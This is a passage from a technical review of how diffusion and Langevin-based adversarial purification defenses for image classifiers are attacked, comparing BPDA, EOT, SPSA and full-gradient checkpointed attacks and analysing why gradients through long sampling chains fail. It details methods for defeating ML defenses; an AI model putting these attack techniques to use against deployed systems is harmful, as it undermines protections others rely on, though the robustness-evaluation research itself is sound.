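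To check their substitute, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their defense with only one optimization step, for which they could compute exact gradients. Attacks using the substitute and attacks using exact gradients both succeeded on about 51% of images. This match is encouraging, but a one-step purifier is the easiest case for a one-step approximation. The full defense takes several steps, so exact gradients might lower its score further than the substitute does.

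Adaptive attacks are still not always the main test of a defense. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) uses a diffusion purifier to protect detectors of faked speech. Most of its tests assume an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier, and a separate experiment covers one who does.

### How the identity fails on a long chain

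Croce and colleagues warn that the identity approximation can become weaker when a purifier runs for many iterations. A two-pixel image shows why. Any change to it combines a change in brightness, which moves both pixels the same way, and a change in contrast, which moves them in opposite directions. Suppose the purifier leaves brightness changes alone but shrinks contrast changes by 2% at every step.

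Suppose also that at the purified image, the loss rises by one unit when the first pixel increases by one unit, and by two when the second decreases by one. An attacker using the identity brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, each by the full budget $\epsilon$. This changes only the contrast, and the chain shrinks it. If it reached the classifier intact, it would raise the loss by $3\epsilon$. Darkening both pixels would raise the loss by only $\epsilon$, but the chain would leave that change untouched.

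| Purification steps | Share of the contrast change that survives | Rise in loss from the identity attack | Rise in loss from darkening both pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $2.45\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| 55 | 33% | $0.99\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| 100 | 13% | $0.40\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| 1,500 | almost none | almost zero | $\epsilon$ |

The identity attack makes the same choice at every chain length. This choice is right for 10 steps, but from 55 steps onward, darkening both pixels would work better. At 1,500 steps, the attacker uses the entire perturbation budget on a change that never reaches the classifier. A useful perturbation exists at every chain length, but averaging over more draws would never reveal it. Something similar may explain why the identity attack on the smooth EBM of 2026 was much weaker than the attack with exact gradients.

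Real chains are more complicated because they act on 3,072 values at once and can amplify some changes while shrinking others. Mitchell argues that the purifier is slightly chaotic and magnifies small differences between one attack step and the next. On this view, an attacker can't get informative gradients through the chain. Mitchell counts this as an effective defense against BPDA, although harmful perturbations may still exist.

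Croce and colleagues found a way to strengthen the attack without differentiating the purifier. They take the classifier's gradient at the intermediate images as well as the final one, and average the results:

$$\Delta(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x_k} L(f(x_k), y),$$

where $x_k$ is the image after $k$ purification steps. This pushes the whole sequence of images toward misclassification.

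Croce and colleagues tried averaging the gradients on a purifier by Shi and colleagues, which adjusts an image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. The purifier takes five optimization steps for each of 11 limits on the size of the correction, then keeps the best result. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 51.02%, which Croce and colleagues reduced to 3.7% with 1,000 attack steps. Averaging the gradients does not explain the whole drop, however. The original figure came from a one-step attack on the classifier alone, so much of the drop could have come from including the purifier in the attack or from taking many more steps.

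Applying this method to every step of the Langevin chain would require 1,500 classifier gradients per draw, which by Mitchell's timings would make each draw take about 31 times as long. Using 15 evenly spaced images would add only about 30% to the time, but the attack might not improve much, because the average still contains no derivative of the chain. In the two-pixel example, if the classifier's gradient is the same at every intermediate image, averaging leads to the same useless change in contrast. The attacker needs to know how the chain affects each kind of change to discover that darkening both pixels works better.

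## Exact gradients through purifiers with few steps

If a purifier takes only about ten steps, an attacker has enough memory to compute the true gradient of each draw instead of using the identity approximation. Researchers tried this full-gradient attack on short purifiers years before anyone ran it on 1,500 steps, and it didn't always work well.

### The early Langevin defenses

Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, introduced the Langevin purifier MALADE. It has no energy function. Its steps come from a denoising autoencoder, a network $r$ that learns to restore images after someone adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is small, the correction the network makes is proportional to the gradient that a Langevin step needs:

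$$r(x) - x \approx \sigma^2\,\nabla_x \log p(x).$$

A plain chain of this kind can remove the perturbation but still move the image into the wrong class. In one example, it moved an attacked 6 into a neighboring cluster of 5s. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore added a classification term to the autoencoder's training, so that its corrections point toward images of the most likely class. They expected the noise to keep an attacker from steering the chain to a particular weak spot, because the chain would end at a random point within the right cluster.

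MALADE barely helped on CIFAR-10. PGD with 100 steps and the 8/255 budget reduced accuracy to 0.48% with MALADE and to 0.00% with no defense. Putting MALADE in front of an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy from 32.86% to 33.89%.

MALADE looked much stronger on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but surprisingly, two attacks that ignored the purifier beat one that targeted it. With a budget of 0.4 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, PGD with full knowledge of the defense left accuracy at 93.51%. Perturbations computed on the bare classifier reduced accuracy to 90.11%, and those computed on a separate, adversarially trained network reduced it to 76.87%. BPDA with EOT reduced it further, to 62.15%, and Srinivasan and colleagues sensibly took the worst result as their measure of robustness.

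*Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) and *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl et al., 2019) also backpropagated through the sampling to test early EBMs that double as classifiers. Du and Mordatch gave each class its own energy and labeled an image with the class of lowest energy. Before classifying, they ran ten Langevin steps and kept the result within 0.03 of the incoming image. PGD was less successful when they included these steps in the gradient than when they left them out.

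Hill and colleagues later attacked both models with PGD on the classifier alone. Ten Langevin steps raised accuracy on the attacked images from 32.19% to 36.74% for Du and Mordatch's model and from 9.29% to 12.55% for the other. Even these small gains may overstate the benefit of purification, since attacks that ignore it are weak. This attack was still as strong as the published end-to-end attacks, or much stronger.

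That shouldn't happen if the end-to-end attack is working. Hill and colleagues suspected that the cause was the second derivatives of the energy, which can make the exact gradient a poor direction for the attack to follow. So an attacker who computes the gradient exactly still has to check that following it improves the attack.

### A purifier with all its noise at the start

Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), which Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a faster alternative to long Langevin chains, is a cleaner test. Like MALADE, it has no energy function. A score network $s(x)$ looks at a noisy image and outputs the direction toward a cleaner one. The purifier adds noise once and then follows the network:

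$$x_0 = x + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.25^2 I), \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s(x_{t-1}).$$

The starting noise has a standard deviation about eight times the attacker's 8/255 limit. It is meant to mask the perturbation, and it also makes the image resemble the noisy images the network was trained on. To choose each step size $\alpha$, the purifier makes a tiny trial move and measures how quickly the score shrinks. After about ten steps, the image goes to an ordinary classifier, and the defense averages the class probabilities over ten draws. Accuracy on clean images is 86.14%.

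All of the randomness lies in the starting noise $\varepsilon$, so the draw is deterministic once the attacker fixes it. A Langevin chain, by contrast, adds new noise at every step. The steps are also easy to differentiate. A network outputs them directly, so backpropagation needs only first derivatives, not the second derivatives that an EBM requires.

Because ADP classifies noisy copies of the image and combines the results, Yoon and colleagues could treat it as a form of randomized smoothing, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the right class wins on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up on a share $p_B$. Then no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

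$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the winner. This is no help against the usual attack. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a guarantee that far out would require the right label on all but about two in a trillion noisy copies. For the 8/255 budget, the evidence has to come from attacks.

### The designers' own attacks

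Yoon and colleagues tested ADP more thoroughly than most designers test their defenses. Their main attack used BPDA with the identity and 15 EOT draws per step, and robust accuracy was 70.01% after 40 steps and 69.71% after 100.

They also designed two joint attacks, in which each step tries to fool both the classifier and the purifier. One adds the sign of the score to the sign of the classifier's gradient. This pushes the image toward a region where the score is small, in the hope that the purifier will change it little. The other replaces the score with the total change that purification makes to the image. Neither beat plain BPDA, probably because the purifier always starts from a very noisy image, however natural the attacker's version looked.

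The last attack, SPSA, is a black-box attack: it needs only the defense's outputs. The attacker picks a random vector $v_j$ of plus and minus ones, moves the image a small distance $\delta$ along it in both directions, and compares the losses. Averaging over $N$ such vectors gives an estimate of the gradient,

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{L(x+\delta v_j) - L(x-\delta v_j)}{2\delta}\, v_j .$$

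Yoon and colleagues ran the same attacks on a version of ADP with no starting noise, which had a natural accuracy of 90.60%. (That version needed no EOT, because it is deterministic.)

| Attack | Robust accuracy with starting noise | Robust accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 70.01% | 76.87% |
| Joint attack using the score | 70.61% | 80.81% |
| Joint attack using the full purification | 78.39% | 80.58% |
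| SPSA | 80.80% | 47.6% |

### When the black-box attack wins

The 47.6% robust accuracy under SPSA should have cast doubt on the BPDA result. A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run SPSA, so the white-box robust accuracy of the noise-free version is also at most 47.6%. BPDA had missed a way to break more than a quarter of the test images.

SPSA's estimate is also crude. Yoon and colleagues allowed 1,280 queries, enough for 640 pairs, to estimate 3,072 derivatives. If the loss is locally linear and every pixel value matters equally, each estimated sign is correct only about 68% of the time. An attack with a good gradient should easily do better than SPSA. The identity gradient did 29 points worse, so it probably pointed in poor directions for much of the attack.

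The result showed a weakness in the noise-free version, which Yoon and colleagues took as a reason to add noise. It was also evidence against BPDA, which they then used as their strongest test of the noisy version. Their table of attacks includes a full-gradient attack, but they report no accuracy for it.

With starting noise, SPSA does worse than BPDA. Although a white-box attack that loses to SPSA must be a bad one, beating SPSA is only weak evidence that BPDA is a good one. If the two queries in a pair use different starting noise, much of the difference between their losses comes from the noise, and SPSA has trouble detecting the effect of $v_j$.

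A second odd result came when Yoon and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the starting noise. Under BPDA with EOT, accuracy was about 6% at 0.05, 41.06% at 0.10 and 70.01% at 0.25, but 76.87% with no noise at all. It is hard to see why a little noise would destroy a defense that was robust without any. The more likely explanation is that BPDA was failing against the noise-free version, though the comparison isn't exact because that version used hand-tuned step sizes.

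To recover natural accuracy, Yoon and colleagues tried a detector that gives images with a large score the full 0.25 noise and the rest only 0.05. Natural accuracy rose to 95.74%, and robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT was 69.85%. But they also found that images from the joint attacks, unlike most attacked images, did not usually have larger scores than natural ones. An attacker who keeps the score below the threshold would face only the 0.05 noise, where BPDA had already reduced accuracy to about 6%. They report no joint attack on this variant, so the 69.85% is weak evidence of robustness.

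A purifier by Alfarra and colleagues adjusts each image to make the classifier more confident in its initial prediction. This almost never changes the label, so it can't correct a mistake, but it flattens the loss and gives PGD little gradient to follow. Alfarra and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 79.2%. Croce and colleagues measured 66.6% using RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, and got the same accuracy without the purifier. They recommend running black-box attacks on any defense of this type to check that it improves on the classifier alone.

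### Differentiating ADP directly

Croce and colleagues pointed out that attacking ADP does not require BPDA, because the purifier consists of forward passes through a network, which standard software can differentiate. They attacked the full defense with 10 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and averaged each gradient over 200 draws. Robust accuracy on 1,000 test images was 33.7%, less than half of the published 69.71%.

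The gradient was not strictly exact because they left out the adaptive step size calculation, but including it did not improve the attack. They also used a publicly available score network. Natural accuracy was 86.9%, close to the original, so the drop is unlikely to be due to a weaker copy of the defense.

Croce and colleagues report a result of 33.7% ± 0.54. The ± covers only the defense's randomness, because they ran it five times on the same attacked images. With 1,000 images, the choice of test images adds a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is still far smaller than the 36-point fall.

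*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reached almost the same figure with a different method. Lee and Kim used ordinary PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, and backpropagated through the whole purifier. On 512 images, robust accuracy was 33.48%, compared with 66.91% when they used the identity approximation with the same number of draws.

### How much came from the gradient

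Croce and colleagues replaced the identity approximation with a direct gradient and used 200 draws per step, where Yoon and colleagues had used 15. Either change could have strengthened the attack, but the published results nearly separate the two effects.

| Attack on ADP | Gradient | Steps | Draws per step | Total draws | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Identity | 40 | 1 | 40 | 76.46% |
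| Yoon and colleagues | Identity | 40 | 15 | 600 | 70.01% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Identity | 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 69.71% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Identity | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 67.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Identity | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 66.91% |
| Croce and colleagues | Direct | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 33.7% |
| Lee and Kim | Direct | 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 33.48% |

Three of these attacks used 2,000 draws per image. The two that used the identity left accuracy at about 67%, and the one that used the direct gradient left it at about 34%, so extra computation alone can't explain the difference.

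Going from 15 to 50 draws lowered accuracy under the identity attack by 2.4 points. If that trend continued, 200 draws would bring it to around 65%. On that rough estimate, the extra draws account for about 5 of the 36 points that ADP lost, and the better gradient accounts for the other 31.

Lee and Kim's two attacks are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same team ran both against the same defense with 20 draws each. Changing the gradient lowered ADP's score by 33 points. The full-gradient attack also ran for twice as many steps, but steps seem to matter little here, at least with the identity. Yoon and colleagues gained only 0.3 points by going from 40 steps to 100.

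The comparison lacks a run of the full-gradient attack with one or five draws on the same images. Extra draws may help more when the gradient is unbiased. The two direct attacks suggest that 20 draws are plenty if the attacker takes enough steps, since using ten times as many draws with a twentieth of the steps gave the same result.

An attack with good gradients can still be weak. Lee and Kim also ran AutoAttack, the automatic set of attacks by Croce and Hein, with 20 draws, and ADP's accuracy under it was 59.53%. AutoAttack includes APGD, the method that lowered accuracy to 33.7% in the other evaluation. One possible reason for the gap is that AutoAttack stops working on an image once the classifier mislabels it, even though a random defense may have produced that wrong label by chance.

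ADP kept some accuracy, whereas the same classifier with no purifier scores 0%. Either ADP protects up to a third of images or the attacks are still too weak. Its protection looks better against smaller perturbations. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, less than a third of the length that the 8/255 budget allows, Lee and Kim's full-gradient attack left it with 73.32% accuracy. But at 8/255 ADP is far behind adversarial training, and Croce and colleagues found that it makes classification 176 times slower.

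ADP also takes about as many steps as this direct method can comfortably handle. Lee and Kim ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte graphics card when they backpropagated through more than 20 steps of a diffusion model. The Langevin defense takes 75 times as many steps, although its network is far smaller.

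## What the derivative of a long chain tells an attacker

Even with unlimited memory, an attacker who differentiates through all 1,500 Langevin steps may not get a useful gradient. That gradient depends on the curvature of the energy function, which automatic differentiation computes as zero for the 2021 defense's energy network.

### The derivative of a Langevin chain

To differentiate one draw, the attacker holds its noise fixed and works out how a slight change to the incoming image would change the purified one. In any one Langevin step, the noise adds the same amount to both versions of the image, so it drops out of the comparison. A tiny change $\delta$ in the image $x_k$ becomes

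$$\Big(I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x_k)\Big)\,\delta$$

in the next image. Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 U$ is the Hessian, a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix of the energy's second derivatives. The Hessian describes how the energy gradient differs between neighboring images. The derivative of the whole chain is the product of all these matrices:

$$D = \Big(I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x_{K-1})\Big)\cdots\Big(I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x_1)\Big)\Big(I - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x_0)\Big).$$

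In the product, the factor for the first step is on the right and the factor for the last is on the left, and the order generally matters. The noise determines which images the chain visits and therefore which Hessians go into the product, so $D$ depends on the noise draw even though the noise does not appear in the formula.

Backpropagation computes the gradient without building these matrices. It starts with the classifier's gradient $g$ at the purified image and works backward, subtracting $\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x_k)\,g$ from $g$ at each step. The identity attack (BPDA) skips all 1,500 subtractions and uses the classifier's gradient unchanged.

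An image with a single pixel value shows how large the corrections can be. If the energy has constant curvature $c$, as $U(x) = cx^2/2$ does, each step multiplies a perturbation by $1 - 0.00005c$ when $\tau = 0.01$. Over 1,500 steps this comes to

$$(1 - 0.00005c)^{1500} \approx e^{-0.075c}.$$

| Curvature $c$ | Shape of the energy | Factor after 1,500 steps | What an 8/255 change (0.031) becomes |
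|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Steep valley | 0.0006 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | Gentle valley | 0.47 | 0.015 |
| 0 | Constant slope | 1 | 0.031 |
| −50 | Hilltop | 43 | 1.3 |

The last change is larger than the whole brightness range, so a real image would leave the hilltop long before the chain ended. Shrinkage in valleys and growth on hilltops can also cancel out along the same path. For example, a small perturbation stays about the same size overall if the chain spends 1,000 steps at a curvature of 10 and 500 at −20.

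Some directions have much more curvature than these examples. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* recommends a step size close to the standard deviation of the data in the direction where images vary least. If the density in that direction is Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$, the curvature is $1/\tau^2$, or 10,000 when $\tau = 0.01$. Each step then halves a perturbation in that direction, and ten steps remove 99.9% of it. But the 2021 defense gave almost no protection with ten steps, so harmful perturbations probably survive in directions with much less curvature.

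With one pixel, the factor is positive for any curvature below 20,000. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so on a single draw the identity attack would take the same steps as one using the true derivative. The same holds for a larger image if each pixel has a separate curvature. The identity gives the wrong sign only when the Hessian links pixels, as in the earlier two-pixel example, where the purifier shrank contrast but left brightness unchanged.

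### When the second derivative is zero

Many energy networks use an activation function called LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant such as 0.2. The other layers in these networks are usually linear, so the energy is piecewise linear. Its graph is made of a huge number of flat facets joined at creases, and its gradient is constant on each facet and changes only at the creases.

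The second derivative is therefore zero everywhere except on the creases, where it does not exist. Automatic differentiation uses the formula for the facet the image is on, so it returns a Hessian of zero. Every factor in the product is then $I$, and so is $D$. As Du and colleagues point out, an attacker who backpropagates through all 1,500 steps gets the same identity gradient as with BPDA.

Consider a one-pixel example with energy $U(x) = |x|$. Without noise, each Langevin step moves the pixel 0.00005 toward zero, so 1,500 steps can move it by 0.075. Starting points of 0.05 and −0.05 both reach zero after about 1,000 steps and then stay within 0.00005 of it, so changing the input from one to the other barely changes the output. But the slope of $|x|$ is constant on either side of zero, so each step's derivative is 1, and the computed derivative of the whole chain is also 1. An attacker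 who trusted this derivative would expect the purifier to preserve every change to the input.

The software computes this derivative correctly. If the starting point moves by much less than 0.00005, the endpoint usually moves by the same amount. But PGD moves each pixel value by 2/255, about 157 times as far as one of these Langevin steps, and a change of that size barely affects the endpoint.

Averaging the computed derivative over noise draws does not give the derivative of the average output. With noise in the chain, the average output is a smooth function of the input, with a slope below 1 near zero. The computed derivative is still 1 in every draw, so its average is also 1.

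Rounding off the corner of $|x|$ does help. The energy $\sqrt{x^2 + 0.01^2}$ is never more than 0.01 away from $|x|$, but it curves near zero. A noiseless chain that starts at 0.05 now ends at about 0.0005, and the computed derivative is about 0.06. The purifier behaves almost as before, but the attacker can now see from the derivative that it erases most of a small change to the input.

### The energy network in the 2021 defense

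The equivalence with BPDA applies to the 2021 defense only if its energy has no other source of curvature. Hill and colleagues took their network design from *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). The network has five convolutional layers, which are linear, with a LeakyReLU after each of the first four. The last layer outputs the energy directly. The design has no normalization layers, attention or squared terms.

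Nijkamp and colleagues list three widths for this network. The narrowest has 693,569 parameters, which is consistent with the "less than 700K" that Hill and colleagues report. The next has about four times as many.

Some earlier EBMs added a Gaussian prior to the energy. This term is proportional to the squared length of the image, so it does have curvature. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* found it unnecessary, and Hill and colleagues define the energy as the network's output alone. The prior would not have helped the attacker, because its curvature is the same in every direction. It would scale the whole gradient by one positive number and leave the sign of every component unchanged.

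A full-gradient attack on the 2021 network would therefore have needed far more computation than BPDA to compute the same gradient. With the same settings, it should also have left robust accuracy at about 54.90%. A tester could easily have concluded from that agreement that the identity approximation was accurate.

Du and colleagues retested the original network with BPDA and measured 53.5%. Their 6.08% is for the EBM they retrained with a smooth activation function to get an informative gradient. They leave full-gradient attacks on non-smooth networks to future work, so the original defense has not had a comparable test.

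The missing second derivative is a better explanation for why the smooth version is easier to attack than their other suggestion, that LeakyReLU makes gradients vanish. A slope of 0.05 at each of five layers would shrink a gradient by a factor of about three million, but only if the inputs were negative at every layer. Their smooth replacement has an even smaller slope for strongly negative inputs, about 0.02, so this effect would be worse in the smooth network.

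### The argument from chaos

Hill and colleagues gave a different reason why gradients through the chain would be uninformative, which Mitchell later repeated. They argued that the chain is chaotic and drives nearby images apart exponentially fast, so PGD could not use information from its previous step.

The usual measure of chaos is the maximal Lyapunov exponent,

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{|\delta X(t)|}{|\delta X(0)|},$$

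where $\delta X(t)$ is the separation at time $t$ between two copies of the system that start extremely close together. If $\lambda$ is positive, the separation grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$. If it is negative, the copies converge.

Hill and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ with a method that Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1976. In its standard form, a program runs two copies of the system from nearby starting points for a short time and records the factor by which their separation grows. It then moves the second copy back to the original distance from the first, keeping the direction of the separation, and repeats this many times. The resets are necessary because the distance between two images is bounded. The exponent is the average logarithm of the growth factors divided by the time between resets.

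When the noise in each step was multiplied by a factor $\eta$, where $\eta = 1$ is the actual defense, the Lyapunov exponent was about zero at low noise and positive at high noise. The transition was just below $\eta = 1$. Images were realistic only in a narrow range around $\eta = 1$. With less noise they became oversaturated, and with more they became grainy. A defender therefore can't make the chain much more chaotic without ruining the images.

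Hill and colleagues also suggested looking for other chaotic transformations that could protect classifiers.

### Problems with the measurement

"Just past the transition" could describe very different amounts of chaos. The plotted exponents run from 0 to about 0.3, but the text gives no value for $\eta = 1$. If the unit of time is one Langevin step, an exponent of 0.001 would magnify a tiny difference between two images by a factor of about 4.5 over 1,500 steps. An exponent of 0.01 would magnify it about three million times, unless the images first became as different as the energy landscape allowed.

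Hill and colleagues also do not report the distance between the two copies or whether both received the same noise. With different noise, the copies would drift apart even in a non-chaotic system.

The distance matters because the energy is piecewise linear. The definition of $\lambda$ uses an infinitesimal separation, and two copies that close almost always lie on the same facet. They have the same gradient and, with the same noise, make the same move, so their separation never changes. By the strict definition, this network's exponent is zero at every noise level.

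A positive measurement has to come from copies far enough apart for creases to fall between them. For one CIFAR-10 image, the network applies LeakyReLU to 61,440 numbers, and the image moves to a different facet when any of them changes sign. Over distances as large as an attacker's perturbation, the energy can easily behave like a curved surface, and the chaos may be real. But the chaos can't make the computed gradient explode, because that gradient is still exactly the identity.

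Hill and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that the exponent of such a system is at least zero because motion along the gradient neither expands nor contracts. In the one-pixel valley with curvature $c = 100$ and shared noise, the distance between two copies shrinks by 0.5% at every step. This chain is strongly contracting, with an exponent of about −0.005. The noise doesn't affect the distance because it moves both copies equally.

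### How much chaos hinders an attacker

Chaos can ruin exact gradients when the energy is smooth. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) studied programs that differentiate through many repeated steps, including a simulation of a four-legged robot. The derivative is again a product of matrices, one per step. When they chose starting settings that gave many of these matrices eigenvalues larger than 1, the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. With settings that kept the eigenvalues close to 1, it grew little or not at all.

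They also tried to train the robot's controller with gradients that ran through 400 simulation steps, but training failed completely despite an extensive search for better settings. Training worked when they cut off the gradient after a moderate number of steps, but only within a narrow range of cutoffs. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in fluid and other physical simulations. Full gradients explode over long runs of a chaotic system, while gradients that leave out the simulator's own derivatives grow more slowly but become less accurate.

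The identity attack is an extreme form of truncating the gradient. If the EBM is smooth, an attacker could instead truncate it partway, for example by differentiating through the last 100 Langevin steps and treating the other 1,400 as the identity. This gradient would be biased but less likely to explode.

An exploding gradient would matter less to PGD if the attacker used one draw, because PGD's steps don't depend on the gradient's overall size. But when the attacker averages 20 draws, one enormous gradient can outweigh the other 19. If the spread of the gradients grows as $e^{\lambda K}$ while their mean stays the same size, the number of draws needed to estimate the mean grows as $e^{2\lambda K}$. With $\lambda = 0.005$ and $K = 1{,}500$ steps, that is a factor of about three million.

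However, the attacker's target is the expected classifier, and its loss can be smooth even when the loss for each draw is jagged. In Metz and colleagues' robot simulation, the loss over eight steps was rough for any one set of random numbers but much smoother when averaged over many sets. The variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps. A useful direction can therefore exist even when backpropagation is a poor way to find it.

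Their simplest example is a shallow bowl with a fast ripple on it, $(x/10)^2 + 0.1\sin(\omega x) + 0.1$, averaged over Gaussian noise in $x$ with a standard deviation of 0.3. (They write the frequency $\omega$ as $w/\pi$.) At $x = 5$ the bowl's slope is 0.1. When $\omega = 10$, averaging nearly removes the ripple, but the slopes at individual points vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so it takes about 50 samples to reduce the error in the average slope to the size of the bowl's slope. When $\omega = 100$, it takes about 5,000, although the averaged curve has hardly changed.

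A black-box method that compares heights instead of slopes avoids this problem, because the ripple never changes the height by more than 0.1. It would also work on a LeakyReLU energy, since two outputs can differ even when the computed second derivative is zero. But black-box methods need more samples as the number of dimensions increases, and an image has 3,072. The black-box attack on ADP used 1,280 queries. The same number against the 2021 defense would take nearly three minutes per image, even with only one draw per query.

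Results from the 2021 defense also suggest that chaos left some useful information in the gradient. Accuracy was 54.90% under BPDA with averaging and 78.91% under the blind attack. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because BPDA had more chances to find a successful image. But BPDA also became stronger as the number of draws rose to between 20 and 30, as one would expect if the draws shared a signal that averaging could recover.

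Some signal must exist, because the defense can't classify images unless the chain's output depends on its starting point. If an attacker gradually blends a photograph of a cat into one of a ship, and the defense labels both correctly, its average output has to change from cat to ship during the blend, so the expected loss can't be flat everywhere. A change of 8/255 may still be too small to flip the label, since the chain might preserve only large features.

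A positive maximal exponent doesn't rule out such a signal. The exponent describes only the direction in which differences grow fastest, and growth in one direction out of 3,072 is enough to make it positive. The chain may scramble fine texture while it preserves overall shape and color. Chaos could even help an attacker who knew the noise in advance, because a small change to the input could then cause a large and predictable change in the purified image.

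Hill and colleagues suspected that second derivatives had kept end-to-end attacks from finding weaknesses in two earlier EBMs. They were less skeptical of their own defense, where they counted the lack of informative gradients as protection, though it could also be hiding weaknesses.

Du and colleagues got the 6.08% result by averaging only 20 draws per attack step, which suggests that exploding gradients were not a serious obstacle on the smooth EBM. They did not report a Lyapunov exponent for that network, so it is unclear whether the attack succeeded despite chaos or the smooth chain was less chaotic than the original.

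## Exact gradients through 1,500 sampling steps

The smooth EBM gives an attacker informative second derivatives, but using them requires backpropagating through 1,500 Langevin steps on a graphics card with limited memory. Du and colleagues solved this with gradient checkpointing, which stores very little during the forward pass and recomputes each step during the backward pass. They call their method the Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attack (MEFA).

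### Why backpropagation runs out of memory

Backpropagation needs the values that each layer of a network produced in the forward pass. Software such as PyTorch keeps them all in a computational graph until it has finished calculating the gradient. A purifier runs its network at every sampling step, so the graph grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The EBM's weights take up less than 3 MB. But storing its 61,440 activations for one CIFAR-10 image, at four bytes each, takes about 0.25 MB per Langevin step, 370 MB per 1,500-step chain and 7.4 GB for the 20 chains in one attack step. The actual memory requirement is several times larger, because the graph also has to hold the intermediate results of each step's energy gradient.

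Du and colleagues measured the memory use of ordinary backpropagation on a 16 GB card. Memory use rose linearly with the number of Langevin steps, and the card could handle at most 150 steps, a tenth of the full chain.

Diffusion models have much larger networks, so they reach the memory limit in fewer steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking five denoising steps of a 2 GB model on 256-by-256 images takes up to 25 GB of memory.

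### Rebuilding one step at a time

Tianqi Chen and colleagues described checkpointing in 2016 as a way to train deep networks with less memory. Applied to one draw of the Langevin purifier, it works as follows:

1. Run the chain forward from the incoming image $x_0$ without building a graph. Save every image $x_k$ and noise vector $z_k$ in the computer's main memory.
2. Classify the purified image $x_K$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Call this gradient $g_K$.
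3. Load the previous image, $x_{K-1}$, and its noise. Run that single Langevin step again, this time with a graph.
4. Backpropagate $g_K$ through the step to get $g_{K-1}$, the gradient with respect to $x_{K-1}$. Delete the graph.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier image until $g_0$, the gradient with respect to the incoming image, is ready.

Step 4 doesn't require computing the full Hessian, which would have 9.4 million entries. The software multiplies each value of the recomputed image $x_{k+1}$ by the matching value of $g_{k+1}$ and adds up the products. It then differentiates this sum with respect to $x_k$, holding $g_{k+1}$ fixed, to get $g_k$.

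A one-pixel chain shows the bookkeeping. Let the energy be $U(x) = x^4/4$, so that its slope is $x^3$ and its curvature is $3x^2$. Use 0.1 in place of $\tau^2/2$ so that a few steps make a visible difference, and leave out the noise. Starting from 1, three steps take the pixel to 0.900, 0.827 and 0.771. If the classifier's gradient at 0.771 is 2, the backward pass goes like this:

| Saved value | Factor for the step that starts there | Gradient passed back |
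|---|---|---|
| 0.827 | 0.795 | 1.59 |
| 0.900 | 0.757 | 1.20 |
| 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.84 |

At each row, the attacker needs only one saved value and the gradient from the row above. The identity approximation would have given the incoming pixel a gradient of 2 instead of 0.84.

With EOT, the attack has to run all 20 chains forward before it can backpropagate, because the loss depends on their average logits. Each chain's backward pass is then independent of the others, so an attacker with limited memory can run them one at a time.

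Rebuilding each step from a saved image gives the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation, apart from rounding. Du and colleagues compared the two methods as far as memory allowed, and the results agreed to between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$, about what single-precision arithmetic allows. A longer chain repeats the same operation more times, but errors in the rebuilt images can't accumulate because every rebuilt step starts from a saved image.

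### Constant memory and its costs

Du and colleagues describe memory use as $\mathcal{O}(1)$ in the number of purification steps, meaning that it doesn't grow with the length of the chain. This is true of the computational graph, which never covers more than one step, and they measured constant GPU memory use up to 1,500 steps.

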